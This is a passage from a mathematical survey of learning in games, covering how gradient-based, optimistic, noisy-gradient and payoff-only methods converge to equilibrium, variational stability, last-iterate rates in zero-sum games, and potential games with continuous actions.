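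- The anchor holds play where F has length of about β_t/η_t, which is of order t^(p−1).
- Each round adds noise with variance of order η_t², and the anchor makes the players forget old noise at rate β_t. The accumulated variance is about η_t²/β_t, so the typical error is of order t^(1/2−p).

The two errors shrink at the same rate, t^(−1/4), when p = 3/4. At p = 1/2, the schedule used for exact gradients, the effect of the noise would never vanish.

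The proof compares the noisy run with a noise-free run from the same start. It measures progress by how far a projected gradient step would move the players, because this quantity changes little between nearby points. The proof still holds if the noise variance grows with the squared distance from the starting point.

These guarantees come with higher regret. Adding up a gap of t^(−1/4) over T rounds gives a regret bound of T^(3/4), which is better than the earlier method's T^(4/5) for an unknown horizon but well above √T. The regret formula above gives the same T^(3/4) bound against arbitrary opponents. At T = 10,000, ignoring constants, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and √T is 100. Players who see only their payoffs face a similar trade-off, since *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that, in zero-sum matrix games, their last iterate must converge more slowly than their average can.

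### Whether this is still gradient learning

The optimistic method is hardly more complicated than gradient play. Each player uses only its own gradients and remembers one of them, so Cai and colleagues treat the method as a plausible model of how players behave. Extragradient is less plausible as such a model because all players must take their trial steps at the same time. Anchored players must count rounds from a common start, and even late in the game their updates pull them slightly towards an action they chose before they knew anything.

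Golowich and colleagues prefer constant steps because a player with shrinking steps gives less and less weight to new information, which makes little economic sense. The methods for noisy gradients need shrinking steps, so by that standard they are less natural than the optimistic method.

A larger difficulty is that the convergence results assume every player uses the method. Suppose that in (0, 1, −1) player 1 takes optimistic steps while player 2 uses gradient play. For small η, the squared distance from the origin then grows by a factor of about 1 + η⁴ per round instead of 1 + η², so play still spirals outward, but much more slowly. Regularizing can work when only one player does it. If player 1 alone subtracts τ(x − c)²/2 from its payoff, small gradient steps by both players converge, but to (0, τc) instead of the origin.

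*Adaptive, Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Strongly Monotone and Exp-Concave Games* (2023) argues for methods that have low regret for a player who adopts them alone and converge when everyone adopts them. Low regret makes such a method safe to adopt first, but it doesn't give the other players a reason to follow, because gradient play with suitable step sizes already has regret of the same order.

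## Variational stability and noisy gradients

Extragradient, optimistic and anchored steps make play converge even where F does not pull it toward equilibrium. Ordinary gradient play needs that pull, but it can converge under a weaker condition than strict monotonicity. Monotonicity is a condition on F at every pair of joint actions, but proving that play converges to an equilibrium x* only requires comparing each joint action with x*.

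Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016), in *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions*, call a joint action x* variationally stable if

F(x)·(x − x*) > 0 for every allowed x ≠ x* in some neighbourhood of x*.

If the inequality holds for every allowed x ≠ x*, then x* is globally stable. The players' combined gradient points towards x*, although one player's gradient may point away. A small enough gradient step from x brings the players closer to x*, because the movement towards x* outweighs the overshoot.

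Rosen's stability proof showed that the equilibrium of a strictly monotone game is globally stable in this sense. Under Rosen's weighted condition, the same inequality holds for F_r.

A globally stable point is the game's only Nash equilibrium, even if the payoffs are not concave:

1. Let player i alone move from x_i* towards another action. By stability, its payoff has no upward slope in that direction anywhere along the way, so the move never pays.
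2. A second equilibrium y would satisfy F(y)·(x* − y) ≥ 0, which contradicts stability at y.

Variational stability can also be defined for sets, to cover games with many equilibria. A closed set X* is stable if, for each x* in X*, the product F(x)·(x − x*) is zero when x is in X* and positive at all other nearby x. In the game (1, 1, 1), the equilibria are the points with x + y = 0, and the product is (x + y)² for every equilibrium x*, so the line is globally stable. The set of equilibria is also globally stable in any cocoercive game that has an equilibrium.

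The zero-sum game (0, 1, −1) does not qualify, because F(z)·z is zero everywhere. Gao and Pavel call such an equilibrium merely variationally stable. Their second-order method, which gives players' motion something like momentum, converges to such equilibria in continuous time without assuming monotonicity. Some later papers use "variationally stable" for this weaker condition.

### A stable game that is not monotone

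Consider the payoffs

u_1 = −log(1 + x²) − xy and u_2 = −log(1 + y²) + xy.

They give F = (2x/(1 + x²) + y, 2y/(1 + y²) − x). The cross terms cancel in the product with z = (x, y), leaving

F(z)·z = 2x²/(1 + x²) + 2y²/(1 + y²),

which is positive everywhere except at the origin. The origin is therefore globally stable.

The game is not monotone. The symmetric part of its Jacobian is diagonal, with entries 2(1 − x²)/(1 + x²)² and 2(1 − y²)/(1 + y²)². The first entry is negative when |x| > 1, where player 1's payoff is also convex in its own action. For the points (1, 0) and (2, 0), the monotonicity product is −0.2. With very small steps, runs starting from these two points initially move apart, though both move closer to the origin.

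In this game, a small change in one player's action can make the other's best reply jump. If both actions must stay between −5 and 5, player 1's best reply to y = 0.65 is about −0.37, but its best reply to y = 0.7 is −5. Players who start at (5, 5) and switch to their best replies each round cycle through all four corners forever, while small gradient steps from the same start lead to the origin.

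The pull in this game is at most 4 at any distance from the origin, while the overshoot grows with the square of the distance. If the actions are unbounded, players who start at a distance of 10 or more and use a step size of η = 0.1 spiral outward. Variational stability alone therefore does not guarantee that gradient play with a given fixed step size will avoid diverging.

Mertikopoulos and Zhou give a simpler example in which one player chooses several numbers x_ℓ between 0 and 1 and earns 1 − Σ√(1 + x_ℓ). This payoff is convex, but F(x)·x = ½Σ x_ℓ/√(1 + x_ℓ), so the origin is globally stable.

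### Dual averaging with noisy gradients

Mertikopoulos and Zhou study a family of rules called dual averaging. Each player keeps a running score Y_i, adds its estimated gradient to the score and then converts the score into an action:

Y_i ← Y_i − η_t(F_i(X) + ξ_i), and X_i = the action x_i that maximises Y_i·x_i − h_i(x_i).

Here ξ_i is the error in the estimate and h_i is a strongly convex penalty. With h_i = |x_i|²/2, the player chooses the allowed action nearest to its score. This is gradient play, except that the player keeps track of how far its score has gone beyond the edge of the allowed set. With an entropy penalty on probabilities, the rule is exponential weights, which makes each move's probability proportional to the exponential of its score.

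The errors must have mean zero given the past, and their mean square must stay below some σ². They need not be independent, and they may depend on the current actions. The steps must satisfy

Σ η_t = ∞ and Σ η_t² < ∞.

The first condition lets the players' strategies move as far as they need to, and the second keeps the accumulated noise finite. Step sizes of 1/t^b satisfy both conditions when 1/2 < b ≤ 1. With exact gradients, any b with 0 < b ≤ 1 works.

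Mertikopoulos and Zhou prove that play converges to the set of equilibria with probability 1 if the action sets are bounded, F is Lipschitz and the set of equilibria is globally stable. The size of σ affects how fast play converges but not whether it converges.

Their proof shows that the noisy scores eventually stay close to the path of a differential equation whose solutions approach equilibrium. For ordinary gradient play with a single stable equilibrium, there is a shorter argument. Let D_t be the squared distance to x* in round t. Then

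D_{t+1} ≤ D_t − 2η_tF(X_t)·(X_t − x*) − 2η_tξ_t·(X_t − x*) + η_t²|F(X_t) + ξ_t|².

1. The last terms have a finite sum with probability 1, because their expected values are at most a constant times η_t².
2. The error terms ξ_t·(X_t − x*) have mean zero given the past. Weighted by the steps, their sum has bounded variance, so it settles down to a finite limit with probability 1.
3. Suppose the players eventually stayed outside some ball around x*. On a bounded set, the pull F(X_t)·(X_t − x*) would then be at least some c > 0, and its weighted sum would be infinite. D_t would fall below zero, which is impossible. So the players come arbitrarily close to x* infinitely often.
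4. Late in the game, the noise and overshoot still to come add up to almost nothing, and the pull never increases D_t. Once the players are very close to x*, they therefore stay close.

Dual averaging needs a different measure of distance. With projection, this measure is the squared distance from the score to x* minus the squared distance from the score to the action. Mertikopoulos and Zhou assume that it goes to zero whenever the actions approach x*, and they state that projection always satisfies this assumption. The assumption holds for intervals, boxes and sets of probabilities, but it fails for a disc with x* on its edge, because a score far outside the disc can keep the measure large even when the action is close to x*.

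### Near a locally stable equilibrium

When x* is only locally stable, one large error can push the players out of the region where the inequality holds, and they may never return. Mertikopoulos and Zhou prove that, for any δ > 0, players who start close enough to x* converge with probability at least 1 − δ if the steps are small enough. Their proof shows that the probability of the accumulated error ever exceeding a threshold ε is at most σ²d²Σ η_t²/ε², where d is the diameter of the set of joint actions, so halving every step divides this bound by four.

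The game (1, 2, 2), with both actions between −1 and 1, has two locally stable equilibria, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). At (1, −1), F = (−1, 1), so player 1 would gain by increasing their action and player 2 by decreasing theirs, but both are already at their limits. A small move inwards makes either player worse off at a positive rate. The same argument holds at (−1, 1) with the signs reversed. The origin is not stable, since F(z)·z is negative along the line towards either corner.

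Mertikopoulos and Zhou call corners like these sharp equilibria. They show that players who start nearby and use dual averaging with projection reach such a corner exactly, in finitely many rounds, with high probability. The scores eventually move too far outward for the noise to bring them back. Ordinary gradient play discards this outward movement at each projection. With normally distributed noise, the players approach the corner, but bad estimates repeatedly move them off it, by smaller amounts as the steps shrink.

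In finite games where players choose probabilities over moves, the locally stable equilibria are exactly the strict ones, in which each player's move is their only best reply. An equilibrium that requires players to randomise is therefore never stable in this sense.

### From low regret to equilibrium

Players can have low regret without converging to a Nash equilibrium, even in a strongly monotone game. The coarse correlated equilibrium of (1, 0.8, 0.8) described earlier is an example. Players who alternate between (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both have negative regret over any even number of rounds, but they never approach the origin.

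Gradient methods have a stronger property than low regret in payoffs. With suitable steps and bounded gradients, each player keeps the sum of F_i(X_t)·(X_{i,t} − x_i*) over T rounds to order √T. In a concave game, this sum is at least the player's regret against x_i*. Adding the sums over all players gives

Σ_t F(X_t)·(X_t − x*) ≤ C√T for some constant C.

For the alternating players, the left side grows by 0.4 per round, so players using such a method could not alternate like this indefinitely.

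If x* is globally variationally stable, then outside any fixed ball around x*, each term in the bounded sum is at least some c > 0. The players can spend at most C√T/c of the first T rounds outside the ball. In the zero-sum game (0, 1, −1), every term is zero, so the bound does not rule out the players circling forever.

Even under stability, this bound permits rare excursions. A player who jumped to the edge of its set in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would add little to the sum but never converge. Small steps prevent such jumps, which is how step 4 of the proof above extends the result from almost every round to every late round.

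Mertikopoulos and Zhou also use this argument to bound the average expected pull when gradients are noisy. With the best constant step size for a known number of steps T, the bound is a constant times 1/√T. If the pull is also at least μ|x − x*|², the average distance to equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4). Stability alone gives no general rate for the last iterate, because the pull near x* can be arbitrarily weak.

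### Separate steps for looking ahead and updating

The optimistic method loses the advantage it had in zero-sum games when gradients are noisy. *No-Regret Learning in Games with Noisy Feedback* (Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and colleagues, 2022) shows this with the game (0, 1, −1), multiplying both players' gradients each round by either 3 or −1 with equal probability. The gradients are correct on average and the error vanishes at equilibrium, but optimistic play still diverges with constant or shrinking steps.

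They repair it by using different steps for looking ahead and for updating. If g_t is the noisy gradient in round t, the players

- play X_t − γg_{t−1}, then
- update X_{t+1} = X_t − ηg_t, with γ larger than η.

The extragradient version, with independent errors at the trial and real steps, shows why this helps. In the example, each round multiplies the expected squared distance to equilibrium by

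1 − 2ηγ + 5η² + 25η²γ².

The pull is proportional to ηγ, but the main noise term is proportional to η². The noise outweighs the pull when γ = η, but the pull is stronger when γ = 10η and the steps are small. For example, with η = 0.02 and γ = 0.2, the factor is 0.9944.

Hsieh and colleagues prove their results for concave games with unconstrained actions and a Lipschitz F, assuming variational stability but not its strict form. They distinguish multiplicative noise, which shrinks in proportion to the gradient, from additive noise, which persists at equilibrium. Under multiplicative noise, suitable constant steps keep each player's expected regret below a constant, and play converges to an equilibrium with probability 1. Under additive noise, the steps must shrink. One schedule takes γ of order t^(−1/4) and η of order t^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, so that the sum of ηγ is infinite and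 the sum of η² is finite, much as in the conditions for dual averaging. Play again converges with probability 1 if the errors have bounded fourth moments.

This version, OG+, requires all players to use the same step sizes and can do badly against arbitrary opponents. A variant, OptDA+, gives past gradients equal weight and lets each player use its own step sizes.

Another version uses adaptive step sizes. Each player sets its steps by dividing by a power of the sum of its own past squared gradients, so it doesn't need to know L or the kind of noise. An exponent q, with 0 < q ≤ 1/4, controls how much larger γ is than η. A larger q helps when everyone uses the method, but regret against arbitrary opponents can then be of order T^(1/2+q).

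| Method | Regret, arbitrary opponents | Regret, additive noise | Regret, multiplicative noise | Convergence of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OG+ | No guarantee | √T, apart from logarithms | Constant | Both kinds of noise |
| OptDA+ | √T | √T | Constant | Multiplicative; unknown for additive |
| Adaptive OptDA+, q = 1/4 | T^(3/4) | √T | Constant | Multiplicative; unknown for additive |

The guarantees against arbitrary opponents assume bounded gradients, as do all the guarantees for the adaptive method. When actions are unbounded, this assumption excludes even (0, 1, −1). *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* (2021) had already proved that, with exact gradients, adaptive steps keep each player's regret below a constant in merely stable games.

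All these methods need a gradient estimate that is right on average. Players who see only their payoffs must estimate the gradient from those payoffs, which introduces bias and more noise.

### Checking the condition

The main weakness of variational stability is that its definition contains x*, which the players and the analyst usually don't know. In the logarithmic example, symmetry suggests the origin as x* and the cross terms cancel there, but few games are this easy to check.

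Mertikopoulos and Zhou use Rosen's Jacobian test with equal weights. If S, the symmetric part of the game Jacobian, is positive definite at every joint action, the equilibrium is globally stable, and this can be checked without finding x* first. A concave potential also guarantees that the set of equilibria is globally stable. Both conditions imply that the game is monotone, so they don't cover games that are variationally stable but not monotone. The logarithmic example fails the Jacobian test because S is positive definite only where |x| and |y| are both below 1.

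If S is positive definite at a known equilibrium, that equilibrium is locally stable. In a concave game, any point to which dual averaging converges is a Nash equilibrium, so an analyst can apply this test there after play has settled. A result obtained then comes too late to help decide whether to let the players start.

An oligopoly in Mertikopoulos and Zhou's paper shows how much the choice of test matters. Firm i supplies x_i at constant unit cost, and the price is a − Σ b_ix_i. S is positive definite exactly when (Σ b_i)(Σ 1/b_i) < (N + 2)², where N is the number of firms. With two firms, this fails when one b_i is more than about 14 times the other. Mertikopoulos and Zhou report that in simulations with 2 to 100 firms and random b_i between 0 and 1, 65 to 75 percent of games pass. Under the exact condition, about 93 percent pass with two firms and almost none pass with 100.

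With Rosen's weights set to r_i = b_i, the weighted Jacobian has off-diagonal entries b_ib_j and diagonal entries 2b_i², so it is positive definite for any positive b_i and any number of firms. The equilibrium is therefore globally stable in the weighted sense, even in the games that fail the unweighted test.

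## Learning from payoffs alone

A seller that sees only its own profit can still estimate how profit depends on price. It changes its price slightly at random and checks whether profit tends to be higher after an increase or after a decrease. A player whose action consists of n numbers can do the same with a one-point estimate. In each round, the player

1. draws a random direction z of length 1,
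2. plays x_i + δz instead of x_i, for some small δ > 0, and
3. multiplies the payoff it receives by (n/δ)z and treats the result as its gradient.

When n = 1, z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the average estimate is

[u(x + δ) − u(x − δ)]/(2δ).

The estimate's expected value is the average slope between the two trial actions. If the slope is Lipschitz, this average differs from the slope at x by at most a multiple of δ. The other players' experiments add an error of the same order. A smaller δ reduces this bias but increases the noise, because each estimate contains the whole payoff divided by δ and so has variance of order 1/δ².

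For example, let x be a seller's price minus the best price, and suppose the seller's profit is 1 − 2x² when the price is too high and 1 − x² when it is too low. The true slope of the profit at x = 0 is zero.

| δ | Possible profits | Possible estimates | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 or 0.99 | 9.8 or −9.9 | −0.05 | 9.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.9998 or 0.9999 | 99.98 or −99.99 | −0.005 | 99.99 |

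The seller must average about 39,000 estimates at δ = 0.1, and about 400 million at δ = 0.01, before the noise is as small as the bias.

A seller who knows roughly what profit to expect can avoid much of this noise. Because z averages to zero, subtracting 1 from each profit before multiplying leaves the average estimate unchanged, but the two estimates at δ = 0.1 become −0.2 and 0.1. Random shocks to profit are harder to remove, and a shock of size σ still changes the estimate by σ/δ.

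### Strongly monotone games

Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018), in *Bandit learning in concave N-person games*, proved that play converges when every player of a strongly monotone game uses one-point estimates. After T rounds, the expected squared distance to equilibrium is of order T^(−1/3), up to logarithms. Let D_t be this quantity in round t. A gradient step of size η gives

D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 2ημ)D_t + 2ηCδ·E|x_t − x*| + η²V/δ²,

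where Cδ bounds the bias and V/δ² bounds the mean square of the estimate. With steps of order 1/t, the noise contributes an error of order 1/(tδ²). Replacing the distance |x_t − x*| by the diameter of the action set makes the contribution of the bias of order δ. The two are equal when δ = t^(−1/3), which gives the rate of Bravo and colleagues.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback*, improved the rate to n/√T for the same error measure. They point out that this matches a lower bound by Shamir up to logarithmic factors. Shamir's bound holds even for a single player maximising a smooth, strongly concave function from noisy payoffs, so learning alongside other players does not worsen the rate.

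Their method changes the region from which players draw trial actions. It uses a self-concordant barrier, a smooth function R that rises to infinity at the edge of the action set and whose curvature changes in a controlled way. At every interior point, the curvature of R defines an ellipsoid that lies inside the set. For actions between 0 and 1, a suitable barrier is −log x − log(1 − x). The region then extends 0.35 to either side of x = 0.5, but only 0.01 to either side of x = 0.01. In several dimensions, the region is narrow in the direction of a nearby edge and wide parallel to that edge. The method also shrinks the region over time, roughly like t^(−1/4).

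The simple estimator is enough for a better rate, although Lin and colleagues report that Bravo and colleagues expected to need a better estimator. The middle term of the inequality above is at most ημD_t + ηC²δ²/μ, so the bias contributes an error of order δ² rather than δ. With δ = t^(−1/4) and steps of 2/(μt), the expected squared distance is of order 1/√T without any barrier.

The barrier improves regret. For smooth, strongly concave payoffs, Lin and colleagues give a regret bound of order √T for their method, compared with T^(2/3) for the best earlier analysis of one-point estimates. If the best action is on the edge of the set, experiments of size δ can lower a player's payoff by an amount of order δ in every round. The barrier lets a player near the edge make smaller experiments toward it.

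Lin and colleagues simulated both methods in 16 oligopolies with 10 to 100 firms. They measured error as the distance from equilibrium divided by one plus the equilibrium's length. After 1,000 rounds, the error was between 0.02 and 0.46. The barrier method had the smaller error in 7 markets and the one-point method in 9. In 15 of the markets, the chosen parameters make full capacity each firm's best output whatever the others do, so firms that knew their gradients would raise output until they reached capacity.

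### Merely monotone games

Earlier work had shown that players who see only payoffs can converge without strong monotonicity, but not how fast. In *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback*, Dong, Wang and Yu (2024) gave the first rate for the last iterate in this setting. Their update uses two penalties on moves away from the current action. One comes from a barrier, which also shapes the trial region as before. The other comes from a convex function p, and its weight relative to the gradient grows with t. For some κ > 0, each u_i + κp must remain concave in player i's own action, which limits how much p can curve relative to the payoffs.

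The expected error is of order T^(−1/4), measured by the Bregman divergence of p. The divergence is the gap between p(x*) and the value at x* of the tangent to p at the players' current action. How tightly this bounds the distance to x* depends on p. In the quartic game from the section on Rosen's condition, a natural choice is p = x⁴/4 for each player. The divergence is then three quarters of the sum of the fourth powers of the actions, so the bound implies only that the distance shrinks like T^(−1/16). Ignoring constants, guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 would take 10³² rounds. Dong and colleagues also suggest p = x for a player with cost x². The divergence of a linear function is always zero, so with this choice the theorem doesn't bound the distance at all.

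The theorem also needs a stronger assumption than the one it states. In the game (1, 1, 1), with both actions between −1 and 1 and p equal to half the squared action, the stated conditions hold and the divergence is half the squared distance. But every point with x + y = 0 is an equilibrium, so the theorem would imply that play converges to all of them at once, which is impossible. The proof works if F minus κ times the gradient of p is monotone, which is true in the quartic game but not in this one.

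Linear payoffs lack the curvature that p relies on, so Dong and colleagues regularize the game with weight T^(−1/6). They prove a rate of T^(−1/6) for the expected value of F(x)·(x − x*). In the zero-sum game (0, 1, −1), this product is zero at every point, so the bound again does not show that play approaches equilibrium.

### Zero-sum games without communication

In some zero-sum games, players choose probabilities over finitely many moves. Each player draws a move from its probabilities and sees the resulting payoff, which may be random even for a fixed pair of moves. Research on these games uses a more informative measure, the gap, which here equals the sum of what each player could gain by changing only its own probabilities.

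In this setting the running average of play can reach a gap of order T^(−1/2). *The Harder Path* shows why actual play cannot match this if neither player sees the other's moves. Player 1 pays player 2 one unit with these probabilities:

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays top | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Player 1 plays bottom | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Player 1 does not know whether ε is positive or negative. At equilibrium, player 2 plays left half the time whatever ε is, but player 1 should play top with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), which is 0.59 if ε = 0.05 and 0.43 if ε = −0.05.

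When player 2 mixes equally, both of player 1's moves lose half the time, so player 1 learns nothing about ε. If player 2 plays left with probability 1/2 + s, the value of ε changes player 1's expected loss from top by 2sε, and detecting this difference takes about 1/(sε)² rounds. If only the average has to converge, s can stay large while player 1 learns, and about 1/ε² rounds are enough. If the gap must be as small as ε during learning, s can be no larger than about ε, and player 1 needs about 1/ε⁴ rounds. The best possible rate in this second case is therefore T^(−1/4).

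This limit applies to the root-mean-square gap. The mean gap can shrink like T^(−1/3), because players can concentrate their exploration in a small fraction of rounds. Suppose that in round t they all explore together with probability t^(−1/3) and otherwise play their best estimate of the equilibrium. After t rounds they have explored about t^(2/3) times, so their estimate has an error of order t^(−1/3), and exploration adds about the same amount to the mean gap. They need a shared random number to coordinate when they explore.

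*The Harder Path* also gives a method that reaches T^(−1/4) without this coordination. It regularizes the game with an entropy penalty of weight τ. The penalty creates a gap of order τ, and the players' distance from the regularized equilibrium after T rounds is of order 1/(τ√T). The two balance at τ = T^(−1/4), so the players must choose T in advance.

Earlier high-probability guarantees had improved from T^(−1/8) to T^(−1/5), the rate in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025). *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) then gave a rate of T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, at every round, without a shared random number or a fixed horizon.

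A player who makes a move with probability w must divide the resulting payoff by w to get an unbiased estimate, so rare moves produce huge estimates. The method limits their effect with a logarithmic barrier, under which a step of size η changes the probability by about ηw² times the estimate. A single payoff of at most 1 can therefore change the probability by only about ηw, a small fraction of its current value. The paper does not calculate the constants in its bound, but states that they "would be high in theory".

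*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) extends the T^(−1/4) rate to zero-sum games in which players choose from general convex sets.

### Seeing the opponent's moves

In the game above, suppose player 1 also sees whether player 2 played left or right, and so can keep separate records for the two cases. When player 1 plays top and player 2 plays left, player 1's loss averages 2/3 − ε. Player 1 can therefore learn ε in about 1/ε² rounds, even while player 2 plays left and right with equal probability.

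*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that players who see each other's moves can reach a gap of order d²/√t, up to logarithms, where d is the number of moves each player has. The bound holds at every round with high probability. Each player estimates the payoff of every pair of moves, solves the estimated game with a logarithmic barrier, and keeps the solution for a period twice as long as the last. Both players compute the same solution from what they have seen, so they don't need to communicate.

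The barrier makes the players keep trying moves that look bad. Hait and colleagues give an example in which each player has three moves, and the players can find out whether the third pair of moves is an equilibrium only by trying other pairs. Those pairs have a gap above 1, so the players can try them only with small probability.

*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) reduces the bound to √(d/t), up to logarithms. No method can do better in general, because if player 2's choice never affects the payoff, player 1 has to find the best of d options from noisy results, which takes about d/ε² rounds for an error of ε.

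Sellers can often see competitors' prices, and a defender may see which target an attacker chose. Hait and colleagues also mention learning from human preferences, where one system picks both answers that a person compares. Other players may see only their own payoffs, and the T^(−1/4) limit applies to them.

### From rates to rounds

The table converts the main rates into rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of moves or dimensions.

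| Game | What players see | Error measure | Rate | Rounds for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly monotone, original analysis | Own payoff | Expected squared distance | T^(−1/3) | 1 million |
| Strongly monotone, improved rate | Own payoff | Expected squared distance | T^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Zero-sum, shared random number | Own payoff | Mean gap | T^(−1/3) | 1 million |
| Zero-sum | Own payoff | Root-mean-square gap | T^(−1/4) | 100 million |
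| Zero-sum | Own payoff and opponent's move | Gap, with high probability | T^(−1/2) | 10,000 |

A squared distance of 0.01 means a distance of 0.1. Reducing the distance itself to 0.01 takes 10¹² rounds at the first rate and 10⁸ at the second.

The constants in a convergence bound can matter more than the exponent. For the entropy method in *The Harder Path*, when each player has two moves and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the root-mean-square gap after T rounds is at most 5·(4/T)^(1/4). This bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after about 250 billion rounds, or nearly 8,000 years at one round per second.

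Zhang's method has a much better exponent, but its guarantee takes just as long to become useful in a game this small. With two moves per player, payoffs between −1 and 1, and 95 percent confidence, the phase that first guarantees a gap below 0.01 lasts at least 225 billion rounds. The better exponent helps at higher accuracy, since reducing the target gap to 0.001 multiplies the number of rounds in the first method's guarantee by 10,000 and in Zhang's by a few hundred at most.

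These figures are upper bounds, so play may converge much sooner. The lower bound in *The Harder Path* has such a small constant that it does not rule out a gap of 0.01 in the first round. Hait and colleagues ran their method and five others for 10 million rounds on two simulated security games, one with 61 and 21 moves for the two players and the other with 39 and 35. Hait's method had the smallest gap in both games, and for most of the methods the gap shrank at about the predicted rate.

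## Potential games with continuous actions

Most of the convergence proofs so far track the players' distance from an equilibrium. In a potential game, a proof can instead track a single function, the potential, which rises whenever one player improves its own payoff while the others keep their actions fixed. Such a proof doesn't require the players to move closer to a particular equilibrium, so it also covers potential games that have several equilibria or are not monotone.

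Monderer and Shapley gave the standard definitions in 1996. Suppose one player changes its action while the others keep theirs. A function P of the joint action is

- an exact potential if P always changes by the same amount as that player's payoff,
- a weighted potential if the payoff changes by w_i times the change in P, where w_i > 0 is fixed for each player i,
- an ordinal potential if the two changes always have the same sign.

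A game with an exact potential is simply called a potential game. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, writes the payoffs of a weighted potential game as

u_i(x) = w_iP(x) + d_i(x_−i),

where d_i depends only on the other players' actions. In an exact potential game every w_i is 1, so the players share the payoff P, apart from terms they cannot influence. For example, let x and y be the outputs of two firms, and let 1 − x − y be the price minus the unit cost. The profits are (1 − x − y)x and (1 − x − y)y, and P = x + y − x² − y² − xy is an exact potential. Firm 1's profit differs from P by y² − y, which firm 1 cannot change.

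Ordinal potentials exist in more games than exact potentials. In *Oligopoly, Complementarities, and Transformed Potentials*, Nocke and Schutz (2025) find one for price competition between firms that each sell several products, provided the ratio of two products' sales does not depend on the price of a third. This gives a simple proof that an equilibrium exists, because no firm can gain by changing only its own prices when the potential is at its maximum.

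### The symmetry test

If P is an exact potential of a smooth game, then P and u_i have the same slope in player i's action, so F = −∇P. The game Jacobian is therefore minus the matrix of second derivatives of P. This matrix is symmetric, so player j's action affects player i's marginal payoff exactly as much as player i's action affects player j's marginal payoff.

Conversely, if J is symmetric at every joint action, integrating F along the line from a fixed allowed point gives a potential. With the origin as that point,

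P(x) = −∫₀¹ F(tx)·x dt.

We can check this by differentiating the integral with respect to x_j. By symmetry, the resulting integrand is the derivative of tF_j(tx) with respect to t, so it integrates to F_j(x). The partial derivative of P with respect to x_j is therefore −F_j(x), as required.

When J is not symmetric, the formula still gives a function, but not a potential. For the game (1, 3, −3) it gives −(x² + y²)/2, which has no term for the players' effects on each other.

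A game has a weighted potential only if some positive weights r_i = 1/w_i make the weighted Jacobian J_r symmetric. In the two-player quadratic family, this means r_1b = r_2c, which is possible whenever b and c have the same sign. The game (1, 4, 1) has no exact potential, but with weights r = (1, 4) it has the weighted potential −x²/2 − 4xy − 2y².

No comparable test is known for ordinal potentials, according to *Ordinal potentials in smooth games*, which derives necessary conditions instead. At an equilibrium inside the action sets, for instance, two players cannot have cross-effects of opposite sign. The game (1, 3, −3) shows why. Let the players move one at a time around the corners of a small square:

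(s, s) → (−s, s) → (−s, −s) → (s, −s) → (s, s).

Each move raises the mover's payoff by 6s². An ordinal potential would have to rise four times and end at its starting value, so none exists.

### Gradient play as ascent

Suppose the action sets are separate, closed and bounded, and F has Lipschitz constant L. In a potential game, F = −∇P, so gradient play is x⁺ = Π[x + η∇P(x)], which is ordinary gradient ascent on P. Let m = x⁺ − x be the players' joint move.

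1. Since x⁺ is the allowed point nearest to x + η∇P(x), and x is also allowed, ∇P(x)·m ≥ |m|²/η.
2. The gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, so P(x⁺) ≥ P(x) + ∇P(x)·m − L|m|²/2.
3. Together, these give P(x⁺) − P(x) ≥ (1/η − L/2)|m|².

If η < 2/L, each round raises P by at least a fixed positive multiple of the squared length of the players' joint move. P is bounded because the set of allowed points is bounded, so the squared lengths have a finite sum and the moves shrink to zero. By continuity, gradient play leaves every limit point of the sequence unchanged. Each limit point is therefore a critical point of P, meaning an allowed point from which P does not rise to first order in any allowed direction.

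Even if the steps of gradient play shrink, play might drift along a continuum of critical points without converging. Such drifting is impossible if there are only finitely many critical points. In finite games where players choose probabilities over actions, the critical points are the Nash equilibria, and *Regular Potential Games* (2017) shows that almost all potential games have a finite, odd number of them. In those games, gradient play converges to a single equilibrium.

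The limit on the step size matters because the players move simultaneously. In the game (1, 2, 2), L = 3, so steps below 2/3 are safe. With both actions between −1 and 1 and a step of 1, players who both start above 1/2 jump to (−1, −1), then to (1, 1), and alternate forever between these two points, where the potential is lowest. The same step works if the players take turns, since from (1, 1) player 1 moves to −1 and player 2 then has no reason to move.

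Gradient play also ascends a weighted potential, but the players move at different speeds. The ascent works if the step size is below 2/L times the smallest r_i, where L is the Lipschitz constant of F_r.

### Critical points, equilibria and maximizers

Every Nash equilibrium of a smooth potential game is a critical point of P, and every point where P is highest is a Nash equilibrium. Neither statement requires concave payoffs. The converses do need concavity:

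- If P is concave in each player's own action, every critical point is a Nash equilibrium, because the game is then a concave game and the critical points solve its variational inequality.
- If P is concave in all the actions jointly, every critical point maximizes P, so the equilibria are exactly the maximizers.

If payoffs are not concave in the players' own actions, gradient play can converge to a critical point that is not an equilibrium. For example, if a single player has payoff x³ and starts at a small negative action, the player's action converges to zero.

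The game (1, 2, 2) is concave in each action but not jointly. Its potential is

P = −(x² + y²)/2 − 2xy = (x − y)²/4 − 3(x + y)²/4.

The potential P has a saddle at the origin. It equals −3x² along the line y = x and x² along y = −x. On the square where both actions lie between −1 and 1, the other two equilibria are the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where P is 1, compared with 0 at the origin. Each player earns 1.5 at either corner and nothing at the origin.

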